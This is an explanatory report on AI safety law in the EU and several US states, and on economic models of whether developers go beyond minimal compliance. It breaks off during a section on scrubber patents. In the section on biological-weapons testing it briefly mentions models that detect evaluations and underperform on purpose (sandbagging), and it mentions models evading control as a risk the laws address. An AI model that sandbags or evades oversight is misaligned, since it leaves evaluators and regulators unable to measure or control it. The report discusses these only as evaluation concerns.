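# Do open-ended AI safety duties reward stronger methods or minimal sufficient compliance?

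## What open-ended safety duties ask of AI developers

Since 2025, laws in the European Union and three American states have dealt with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models, including help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train these models, and mostly let them choose their own tests and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful behaviour or use of a model, such as a filter on its answers. One practical reason for leaving these choices to developers is that researchers are still working out how to measure what a model can do and how to keep it from doing harm, so a test written into law one year could be of little use the next.

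Freedom of method also carries a risk, because a developer can choose the evidence that will pass with the least effort instead of the evidence that tells it most about its model. Which choice the law rewards depends first on how lawmakers worded the duty.

### Duties about methods, results and plans

A method-prescriptive rule names the test, safeguard or procedure that a developer must use. An open-ended duty states a result or a standard of care, such as adequate mitigation of a risk, and leaves the method to the developer. A fire code, for example, can fix the thickness of a door, or it can require that occupants have time to get out and leave the architect to show that they do. An inspector can easily check a door's thickness, but an architect who has a better way to protect occupants gains nothing from it under that rule. The open-ended requirement gives credit for the better design,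 but the inspector has to judge the architect's argument that occupants will have enough time.

Some laws instead require a company to write a plan and follow it. For frontier developers the plan is usually a safety framework, a published document explaining how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. This resembles an open-ended duty in that the company picks its own methods, but the company also picks how much safety to promise, and an enforcer compares its conduct with the plan rather than with any outside standard. A better method helps a developer meet a duty to reach a result, whereas a developer that must follow its own plan can be fined for breaking any precise promise it adds.

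### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such risks are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models. Only a "small number" of companies fall in this group, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

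Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires a developer to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not list specific tests or set a level of risk at which mitigation is enough. Its requirements that evaluation be both standardised and state of the art are also in tension, because a protocol tends to become standard only some time after it was new.

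Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a developer can show compliance by following an official code of practice. A harmonised standard is a technical norm, and a developer that follows it is legally presumed to comply. A developer that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) appeared in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". Much of the forty-page chapter depends on two definitions. It defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at a given time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond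 best practice".

Best practice therefore depends on what a few companies accept. If they all relied on a weak test and considered it the best available, that test would be best practice. The definition of the state of the art avoids this problem in principle, because a developer cannot reach the forefront of research merely by matching its rivals. But the glossary does not specify who decides where the forefront lies, or how well established a method must be before it counts. For example, it is unclear whether a technique that one laboratory published last month, with one encouraging result, would be at the forefront or a mistake.

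The chapter's demands lean towards the higher standard. Developers that sign commit to evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates that are all "at least state-of-the-art". A recital, which guides interpretation, adds that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. Under another recital, if a developer shows that a different and more efficient method brings "equal or superior safety or security outcomes", the innovation should count as an advance in the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. The code therefore encourages developers to find less expensive ways to reach the same level of safety, though it is difficult to show that the level is the same.

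Several provisions are meant to keep developers' methods up to date. Before releasing a model, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds, and one listed example is a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods. The developer also needs a reason, at least on paper, to keep using an old test. It must record why it chose a particular method, whether that method is best practice, state of the art or something newer, and hand over the record on request.

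The code is only partly open-ended. Its security appendix lists specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption with at least 256-bit security, although a developer may substitute others that achieve the same objective. But the developer writes and justifies its own criteria for the central question of how much risk is acceptable, then applies them with a safety margin. This resembles a duty to write a plan, except that the plan must meet an outside standard. Even adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory complies with the Act. Article 55 and the code together come closer to a true open-ended duty than any American law now in force.

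### The American state laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

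A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors and how it takes account of industry best practices. The statute sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer could comply by describing a modest approach to outside assessment and following it. The developer must review the framework every year and can strengthen or weaken it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

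With each new frontier model, a large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

The ban on misleading statements constrains developers more. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and a large developer may not mislead about its compliance with its own framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The ban limits what a developer can claim given what it knows, but doesn't require it to find out more.

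A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments cut this maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer violates the act by failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report a serious incident or breaking its own framework. Poor mitigation is not itself a violation. The legislature declared that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", the level of precaution at which a court no longer finds a defendant negligent, but that phrase is in the act's opening findings and carries no penalty. SB 53 therefore mainly requires developers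 to write a plan and follow it, and also to be honest. Duties under other laws, including ordinary negligence law, still apply.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same thresholds and basic duty, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York could become more prescriptive in time, because a new office in its financial services department can make rules under the act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, with the same scale of penalties as New York. Its main addition, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is a yearly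 audit by an independent third party from 2028. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act, but need not consider whether a better test was available.

California and New York both came close to adopting more open-ended duties. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. Before its amendment, New York's RAISE Act required safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm and barred developers from releasing models that created such a risk, according to PYMNTS. The amendment replaced that version, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends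 the RAISE Act* reports that it also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Both states ended up requiring developers to follow a plan rather than achieve a result. American experience with these statutes can therefore show much more about published plans than about open-ended duties.

### An example: help with biological weapons

Suppose a developer must show that its new model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer needs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful.

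One option is a question-and-answer test. The developer asks the model several hundred questions on virology and laboratory methods, grades the answers with a program, and compares the score with that of human experts. The test takes a day or two, and the developer can repeat it for every version. If the model scores far below the experts, the developer concludes that it could not help much.

However, a low score can understate a model's abilities. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer even when the model could have answered correctly. An attacker may be able to get the answer anyway, with a clever prompt or by retraining the model. The model may also do better with a search engine, more time to reason or several attempts, or it may detect that it is being tested and underperform, which is known as sandbagging. A high score is ambiguous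 too, because much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies in practical work that written questions hardly test.

The more expensive option is to try to bring out the model's full capabilities. The developer uses a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, gives it tools, adjusts its prompts and may train it further on the relevant biology. It then recruits people with some background in biology and randomly assigns them to work with either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups spend days or weeks on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a weapon, and specialists mark the results without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the model helps, so researchers call this a human uplift study.

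The study's expense does not by itself make it a stronger method, meaning one that lowers risk or measures it more accurately than the methods in common use. If four of 20 people succeed with the model and two of 20 succeed without it, the difference could easily be due to chance. The short test may be enough for a weak model. If the model fails elementary questions even after testers make a serious effort to get its best performance, a long trial would add little. With a capable model, however, a low score may reflect a lack of effort by the testers.

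The EU code lists both question sets and human uplift studies as examples of evaluation methods, but its appendix on evaluations narrows the choice considerably. For the full assessment before release, the code requires state-of-the-art techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, at least equal to those the relevant attackers could use. It also requires qualified staff, adequate computing power and enough time, and gives 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part. A question-and-answer test run over a weekend on the public version of a capable model would not meet these requirements. The code accepts lighter tests for routine checks between full assessments, and it has a separate, lighter treatment for models similar to ones already judged safe. Much else depends on how the AI Office applies words like "appropriate"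 and "adequate" to a particular case.

In California, the outcome depends on what the developer's framework already promises. If it promises "evaluations of biological risk before release", either test is enough. If it promises an uplift study, the developer must run one or publish a changed framework with a justification. Disagreements over such wording do arise in practice, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI kept to its own framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer also could not safely announce that it had ruled out serious help with weapons if its staff knew they had barely tested for it, but it could accurately report a low score on a short test without claiming more.

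If the short test cost $50,000 and the uplift study $2 million, to use rough figures for illustration, the extra $1.95 million would be almost twice California's maximum penalty for a violation, and choosing the short test is not a violation. The fine therefore gives developers little reason to run the longer study. A developer that runs it in California must have other reasons, such as fear of a real disaster, lawsuits, demands from customers or the wishes of its own researchers.

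### Two predictions

Supporters of open-ended duties expect developers to adopt better methods if they are free to choose them. A fixed list would tie developers to the tests known when it was written. Under a standard such as the state of the art, an old method becomes harder to defend once a laboratory publishes a better way to bring out a model's hidden abilities, and no one has to amend the law. A developer can also gain directly from a more accurate test. The EU code requires a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the chance that testers failed to bring out all of a model's abilities, so a developer with a better measurement can argue for a smaller margin and perhaps for fewer restrictions on its product.

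Sceptics expect developers to use the same freedom to submit the cheapest evidence they can defend. A developer knows its model far better than any regulator does, and it writes the documents on which regulators rely. Thorough tests cost more and may reveal problems that delay a release. If a developer shows it can do better, regulators may also demand that improvement from then on, which economists call the ratchet effect. A sensible company therefore aims for minimal sufficient compliance, the cheapest set of measures and documents that it expects regulators to accept as adequate. A safety team with a fixed budget and a release date can end up doing this without bad faith, simply by asking what the rules require.

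Neither prediction has to hold in every case. The outcome plausibly depends on how well the regulator can tell a strong test from a weak one, how much the developer stands to lose, and whether anyone judges the developer's work against that of its rivals. The same company might adopt stronger methods when they also improve its product, as supporters expect, but do the minimum when a method can only produce unwelcome findings, as sceptics expect.

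A filter that blocks dangerous requests while refusing fewer harmless ones pleases customers, so a developer might adopt it regardless of the law. Stronger evidence would be a developer adopting a test that is expensive, has no commercial use and is likely to make the model look more dangerous. If developers covered by an open-ended duty adopt such a test soon after it appears, without an accident or an order prompting them, that supports the first prediction. If they wait until a regulator asks, or until every rival has adopted it, that supports the second.

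Safety frameworks that grow more specific with each version, and that replace weak tests with strong ones, fit the prediction that open-ended duties reward stronger methods. Looser commitments, or longer reports that contain the same tests, would fit the prediction that these duties reward minimal compliance. The most informative action by a regulator would be to reject an evaluation because a better method was available. If regulators never do this, a developer has little reason to expect a better method to matter.

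The California legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, so the existence of a framework is not evidence that the law had any effect. A change in methods after August 2025 in Europe, or after January 2026 in California, may equally come from competition, public pressure or more dangerous models. Within the same months, it is most useful to compare methods that the law gives a developer a reason to adopt with methods that it does not, or developers the law covers with those it does not.

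## Economic models of what a developer gains by exceeding its duty

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how legal duties change the care firms take. Few of their models mention AI, but AI developers face the same choice of whether to spend more on safety than a duty requires. The models' results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what courts and regulators can observe, how much of the harm a firm pays for, and what its rivals do.

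### Paying for all harm or only for falling short

Much of this work begins with accident law, which has two main rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its precautions fell below due care. A duty of adequate mitigation resembles negligence, because a developer that meets the standard owes no penalty even if its model later causes harm.

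*Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown 1973) established the basic result, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out as follows. A firm spends x on care, and an accident causes harm h. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each further dollar. Expected harm is p(x)h, and the best level of care for society, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h. The firm cares only about its average costs and can pay whatever it owes, and courts make no mistakes.

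Under strict liability the firm's expected cost is also x + p(x)h, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, if courts set due care at x*, a firm that spends less than x* has an expected cost of x + p(x)h, while a firm that spends x* or more pays only x. Reaching x* therefore cuts the firm's expected cost by the whole of the remaining expected harm, p(x*)h. Spending more than x* saves the firm nothing, so it stops there.

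Both rules produce the same care in Brown's model, but only because courts know x* and set the standard there. An AI regulator would often have to set a standard before anyone knew the best method. The rules then diverge, as an example with invented figures shows. A developer can buy one of three packages of tests and safeguards. Package A is a short test and a basic filter, B adds outside testers and better filters, and C adds long human trials and close monitoring of users. The bottom three rows of the table give the developer's expected bill, which is the cost of the package plus its expected payments for harm.

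| $ million | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the package | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| Expected harm that remains | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Bill under full strict liability | 2 + 60 = 62 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 25 + 5 = 30 |
| Bill with a clear threshold at B | 2 + 60 = 62 | 10 | 25 |
| Same threshold, but a firm below it pays a tenth of the harm | 2 + 6 = 8 | 10 | 25 |

Under full strict liability, the developer buys C, which is also the best choice for society. With a clear threshold at B, it buys B, because C would cost another $15 million without reducing its liability, even though C would reduce expected harm by $25 million. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm when it falls below the threshold, perhaps because nobody could trace the harm to its model, it buys A and accepts the risk of a claim.

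An open-ended duty with a safety threshold still gives developers a reason to look for cheaper ways of reaching the threshold, but not to go beyond it. Suppose a researcher finds a package that leaves the same expected harm as B but costs $6 million. The developer could switch and save $4 million under a duty that requires B's level of safety, but not under a method-prescriptive rule that names B. The EU code's recital on more efficient methods encourages the same search for cheaper methods.

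Shavell adds that negligence does little to limit how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. Suppose a model would earn its developer $20 million before safety costs and benefit nobody else. With a threshold at B, the developer releases the model, spends $10 million on safety and keeps the other $10 million. But releasing the model is a net loss to society under any package, since even C brings total costs of $30 million. Under full strict liability, the developer would not release it.

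Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must observe how much care the firm took and work out how much it should have taken. But strict liability depends on the firm being able to pay, and for the largest risks it may not be able to.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm can lose no more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

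The same can happen with the three packages. Suppose the possible disaster would cost $10 billion, and its probability is 0.6% with package A, 0.3% with B and 0.05% with C. The expected harm is then $60 million, $30 million and $5 million, as before. A developer with $1 billion in assets can pay at most a tenth of the loss, so it buys A under both strict liability and a threshold at B.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence a firm that takes due care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability more care only makes a bill less likely. Even a firm with limited assets may therefore find due care worthwhile under negligence. For a developer with $2 billion, a fifth of the possible loss, A costs 2 + 12 = $14 million under strict liability and B costs 10 + 6 = $16 million, so it buys A. Under negligence with the threshold at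 B, A still costs $14 million but B costs only $10 million, so it buys B. The next table repeats these sums for other shares of the harm and adds a threshold at C.

| Share of the harm the developer would pay | Full strict liability | Threshold at B | Threshold at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13% | A | A | A |
| 13% to 27% | A | B | A |
| 27% to 50% | B | B | B |
| 50% to 60% | B | B | C |
| Over 60% | C | B | C |

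A stricter standard can therefore make things worse. If a developer would pay for a fifth of the harm and the regulator moves the threshold from B to C, complying costs the developer $25 million. Choosing A costs $14 million, so the developer goes back to A. A regulator that wants C must also make failing to comply cost more than complying.

Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce a firm's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, argues that if care costs money, firms take more of it under strict liability than under negligence, because they would lose that money in a disaster anyway. This objection matters most for small firms with expensive precautions. It changes little in the example, because even package C costs only about 1% of a $2 billion developer's assets.

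### Standards that nobody can pin down

Terms like "adequate" and "state of the art" leave the developer unsure where the threshold lies, whereas the models so far assume it knows exactly. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model a firm that must choose its conduct before it learns what standard a court will apply. They find that this uncertainty has two opposing effects on the firm's incentive to improve its precautions. The incentive is weaker because the firm may escape liability even with poor precautions, but it is also stronger because each improvement makes the firm less likely to have to pay any damages.

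Their formula weighs the two effects at the level of risk that is best for society. F is the probability that a court finds the firm liable at that level, L is the expected harm, and F′ and L′ are the rates at which each grows as the firm takes more risk. The firm's net gain from taking slightly more risk is

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L.

If the result is positive, the firm takes more risk than is best for society. If it is negative, the firm takes excessive precautions. A large F′ means a small improvement greatly reduces the chance of liability, so firms are most likely to take excessive precautions when they know roughly, but not exactly, what the legal standard is. Calfee and Craswell give a plausible case in which firms take too much care even though courts err equally in both directions around the best standard.

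Suppose that, of the three packages, A always fails, C always passes, and B passes with probability q. A developer that fails pays for all the expected harm, so the expected cost of B, in millions of dollars, is 10 + 30 × (1 − q), while C costs 25. If B has an 80% chance of passing, its expected cost is 10 + 6 = $16 million, and the developer buys B. At 50%, it is 10 + 15 = $25 million, the same as for C. Below 50%, the developer buys C. At 30%, for example, the expected cost of B is 10 + 21 = $31 million.

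The result can also be wasteful. If C cost $36 million instead of $25 million, B would be better for society, with a total cost of $40 million against $41 million for C. But a developer that thought B had only a 10% chance of passing would expect B to cost it $37 million, so it would choose C.

A firm's incentive to exceed its duty also depends heavily on what it pays when it falls short. Under the rule used so far, it pays for all the harm. Under another rule, it pays only for the harm that due care would have prevented, and Calfee and Craswell prove that uncertainty can then only lead firms to do too little. If a court requires C and rejects B, the developer owes 30 − 5 = $25 million instead of $30 million, and it moves to C only when B's chance of passing is below 40%. A firm that narrowly misses the standard owes very little under this rule, so it has less reason to exceed the standard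 by a safe margin.

A clear threshold at C would still do better than a vague one. A developer that pays for all the harm would then always buy C, since A would cost it $62 million and B $40 million. The best argument for vagueness is that C may not have existed when lawmakers wrote the duty, but this argument holds only if developers expect the regulator to eventually demand the new method.

Later work suggests that vague rules do little to raise compliance. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that greater uncertainty changes a firm's efforts only slightly in either direction but leaves the firm worse off, because a regulator is more likely to disapprove. This, they say, is why large companies lobby for clear rules, even less favourable ones. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) adds that firms are worse off when regulators are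 more likely to pursue larger departures from the law. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article, concludes that less uncertainty tends to lead firms to more compliant positions. A developer will move suddenly from B to C only if the gaps between the available packages are large and there is serious doubt about the cheaper one. If it can adjust its spending a little at a time, vagueness may change its conduct much less.

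### Precautions that the regulator cannot see

These calculations all assume that the regulator can tell which package the developer bought. If it mistakes A for B, the developer passes with A and saves $8 million. If it accepts B and cannot recognise that C is better, developers have no legal reason to buy C.

A regulator often sees only part of what a developer does. Shavell notes that a court cannot include in its standard of due care anything that it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Negligence therefore gives a firm no legal reason to take such precautions. Strict liability does, because the precautions reduce the harm the firm must pay for, even if no one sees the firm take them. A regulator can easily see how many evaluations a developer ran and how long its report is, but it has much more trouble seeing how hard the staff tried to bring out a model's hidden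 abilities.

In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model, rewards for measured work can reduce unmeasured work. An employee divides effort among several tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. If the employer measures only some tasks and ties pay strongly to them, the employee moves effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better to weaken the rewards, even for the tasks it measures well.

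A safety team has to divide its time in much the same way. Left to itself, a team with 100 working days before a release might spend 60 probing the model and 40 writing up the evidence. If the regulator can judge only the write-up, and rewards a thorough one, the team might instead spend 30 days probing and 70 writing. The report improves, but the company learns less about its model. A team with time to spare would lose much less, so the effect depends on how tight the budget and the release date are.

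### When one developer's work sets the standard for others

A regulator that can't judge a developer's methods on their own can compare the developer with its own past or with its rivals. Both comparisons change what the developer gains by doing better.

Judging a developer against its own past produces the ratchet effect, in which doing better now raises the standard it must meet later. Suppose the regulator accepts B, but a developer that demonstrates C would earn an extra $20 million in the first year from customers impressed by its record. C costs $15 million a year more than B, so the developer gains $5 million. If the regulator then requires C, the developer pays the extra $15 million again in the second year, and it earns nothing extra if customers no longer reward it for doing what is required. After two years it would then be $10 million worse off than if it had stayed with B. A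 developer that foresees this will keep quiet about C or never look for it.

How much exceeding a duty raises later expectations depends on the law. In California, a developer may weaken its safety framework, so an ambitious promise is not legally permanent, though withdrawing it may be embarrassing. Under the EU code, one company's improvement can become an expectation for all companies.

In theory, a regulator can remove the ratchet effect by comparing rival firms. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* studies regulated firms with correlated costs and finds that the effect disappears when the regulator uses information from all of them, however weak the correlation and however long the regulator deals with them. A firm gains by hiding its ability only while the regulator has no other way to learn how hard the task is. Frontier developers train similar models with similar methods, so a regulator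 can learn something about what one developer could do from the work of the others.

*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985), the original proposal of this kind, concerned local monopolies. If a regulator sets a monopoly's price according to the monopoly's own costs, the company has little reason to reduce them. Under Shleifer's scheme, each firm's price depends instead on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. A firm that cuts its costs then keeps the savings, and each firm chooses the cost reduction that is best for society. Shleifer extends the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, and compares it to how Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays hospitals.

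The scheme does not carry over directly to safety, because Shleifer's firms profit from every dollar by which they beat their rivals, whereas a developer that beats a safety threshold usually gains nothing. Suppose the regulator sets the threshold at whatever package most developers use. If the others use B or C, each developer buys the same package to avoid falling below the standard. If they all use A, A is adequate and costs only $2 million. Any of the three can persist without an agreement, because no developer gains by switching first. The EU code's definition of best practice has this weakness.

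A closer equivalent to Shleifer's scheme would charge each developer for its own expected harm and pay it an amount equal to its rival's expected harm. Each developer's bill would then be lowest with C whatever its rival does, for the same reason as under full strict liability. If both buy C, the charges and payments cancel out and each spends only $25 million. The AI laws in Europe and the American states contain no such payments, and the scheme would require someone to measure expected harm, which is the hardest part of the problem.

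It would also tempt developers to collude. If both stayed with A, the payments would again cancel out and each would spend $2 million instead of $25 million. Either could gain for a year by switching to C, but if the other followed, both would face the higher cost from then on. Shleifer warned that firms could defeat yardstick competition by colluding, and Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (2003). Participants repeatedly chose costs and prices for two local monopolies. Each firm's price was capped at the other firm's cost in one version, as in Shleifer's scheme, and at the average of the two costs in the other, where a firm that cut its costs also lowered its own cap.

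In theory Shleifer's version is better, because competing firms should cut their costs to 4, the best level for society, compared with about 13 under the average. But competition leaves each firm a payoff of only 144, against 353 under the average, while perfect collusion pays 400 in both versions. Firms therefore gain far more by colluding in Shleifer's version. In the experiment, participants colluded perfectly more often in that version, and total welfare was lower than under the average. A comparison that puts intense pressure on a few firms may therefore work worse in practice than a gentler one. However, the experiment concerned costs and prices. Safety methods are harder to compare, which could make collusion either harder to maintain or harder to detect.

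*Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two identical firms that interact repeatedly and finds that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. An AI regulator could apply this by rewarding a developer that reveals a weakness in a test that all developers use.

A leading developer may also want the standard to rise. Suppose it has built tools that let it provide C for $12 million, while its rivals would pay $25 million. If the threshold moves from B to C, the leader pays $2 million more and each rival pays $15 million more. Some rivals may then raise their prices or postpone a model, and the leader gains from the stricter rule if this brings it more than $2 million in extra profit. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. This incentive works against the ratchet effect, because a leader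 that expects its improvement to bind everyone has a reason to publicise it.

The leader's interest differs from the public's, though, because the leader gains most from methods that are cheap for itself and expensive for others, whether or not they are the safest. If a different package left the same harm as B but cost the leader $11 million and its rivals $40 million, the leader could profit if it were required, even though nobody would be safer.

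### Developers and the companies that build on their models

Developers also deal with companies that adapt their general-purpose models for uses such as medicine or law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this relationship as a three-step game. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist company that adapts its model, or both. The developer then invests in the model's performance and safety. The specialist sees the result, invests further and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. Either company can walk away, and then neither earns anything.

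An earlier version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues includes a simpler game about safety alone. Revenue equals the product's final safety level, and in this example two companies split it equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further step costs more than the last. With no regulation, each company adds 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.5. Each then earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

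Now the regulator requires a level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. The product already exceeds this, but the rule lets the developer invest nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 by itself. The specialist pays about 0.240 to do so and receives 0.245, so it still prefers to stay in business. The developer also receives 0.245, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it had before. The final level of safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. Any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and at the lower end safety falls by a quarter.

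Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring: the developer cuts its own investment because the law guarantees that the specialist will make up the difference. They prove that in every game with costs of this general shape, if both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation, some weak standard on the specialist will backfire. Letting the two companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue doesn't prevent this. A standard that applies only to the developer never backfires.

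Standards on both companies can benefit everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, each adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5. Each keeps 0.25, more than the 0.1875 it earned without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. A simple promise could not have achieved this, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25. The developer would have known this and not invested 0.5. The law makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

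The EU's duties for models with systemic risk and the American state laws fall mainly on developers, so they don't fit the pattern that backfires in the game, but a rule that applied only to hospitals or banks using AI might fit it. The game also simplifies much that matters for open-ended duties. It assumes that the regulator measures safety perfectly as a single number, penalties are certain, customers pay more for a safer product, and specialists don't compete with one another. Even in the best outcome, both companies do exactly what the law requires, and neither gains by doing more. Safety doubles in that outcome because the regulator chose good required levels.

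### Which assumptions decide the answer

For the three packages, a single condition combines what the developer stands to lose with what the regulator can judge. Let s be the share of the harm that a developer pays for if it fails, and q the probability that the regulator accepts B. Package A always fails and C always passes. Package B then costs 10 + 30 × s × (1 − q), and C costs 25, so the developer buys C only if

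s × (1 − q) > ½.

A developer that pays for all the harm will buy C for legal reasons only if B fails more than half the time. If it pays for 80% of the harm, B must fail more than 62.5% of the time. If it pays for half or less, it will never buy C for legal reasons, even if B is certain to fail. Demanding language therefore achieves little unless developers expect to pay, and large penalties have little effect if regulators accept B anyway.

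Regulators usually impose fines instead of charging for harm. With a fixed fine, the developer buys C only if the fine exceeds $23 million, so that failing with A costs more than C, and the fine multiplied by B's chance of failing exceeds $15 million. California's $1 million maximum is far below either figure. A small fine can still matter when the improvement is cheap. If C cost only $500,000 more than B, a $1 million fine and a 60% chance that B would fail would justify the extra cost.

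Rivals' choices affect the condition through q. A regulator can more easily reject B when other developers have adopted C, and has little basis for rejecting it when they all stay with B. The first developer to adopt C therefore has the weakest legal reason to do so, unless it expects to gain from its rivals' higher costs.

The condition also assumes that C has no commercial value. If C brought in $15 million from customers, its net cost would be no higher than B's, and the developer would need hardly any legal pressure to choose it. The law matters most for methods that customers don't notice, which are often also the hardest for regulators to see.

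## Studies and inquiries from other regulated industries

Firms in other industries have worked for decades under safety and environmental duties that leave them some choices, and researchers and public inquiries have recorded what those firms did. The cases differ greatly in how well an outsider could measure the result lawmakers wanted, from sulphur emissions from a chimney to the fairness of a promotion.

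### Results that an outsider can measure

Coal-fired power plants release sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, and scrubbers remove it from the exhaust. From the late 1970s, American rules required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas, or 70% if the plant's emissions were very low. Congress repealed this requirement in 1990. From 1995, the dirtiest plants instead needed a tradable permit for each ton they emitted. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) used this change to study what kind of invention each system encouraged.

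Suppose a plant's untreated exhaust would contain 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. A scrubber that removes 90% lets 5,000 tons escape, and one that removes 95% lets 2,500 escape. Under the old rule, the better scrubber earned the plant nothing. Under the permit system, the plant needed 2,500 fewer permits, which saved it $250,000 a year at $100 a ton, close to the permit price for part of the 1990s. A scrubber that cost less to run saved money under both systems. Popp therefore expected inventors to concentrate on cost before 1990 and to work on both cost and removal afterwards.

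To test this, Popp counted American patents on sulphur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997 and matched them with records of 180 scrubbers. For each year, Popp calculated a stock of knowledge in which a patent counts most about four years after its grant, then loses weight as newer inventions replace it. Popp then checked whether scrubbers installed when this stock was larger removed more gas or cost less to run, after allowing for differences in regulation, coal and other conditions.

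| Estimated effect after four years | Patents from before the change | Patents from after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the removal rate from one year's patents | 0.02 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |
| Saving in a scrubber's yearly running costs from one patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |

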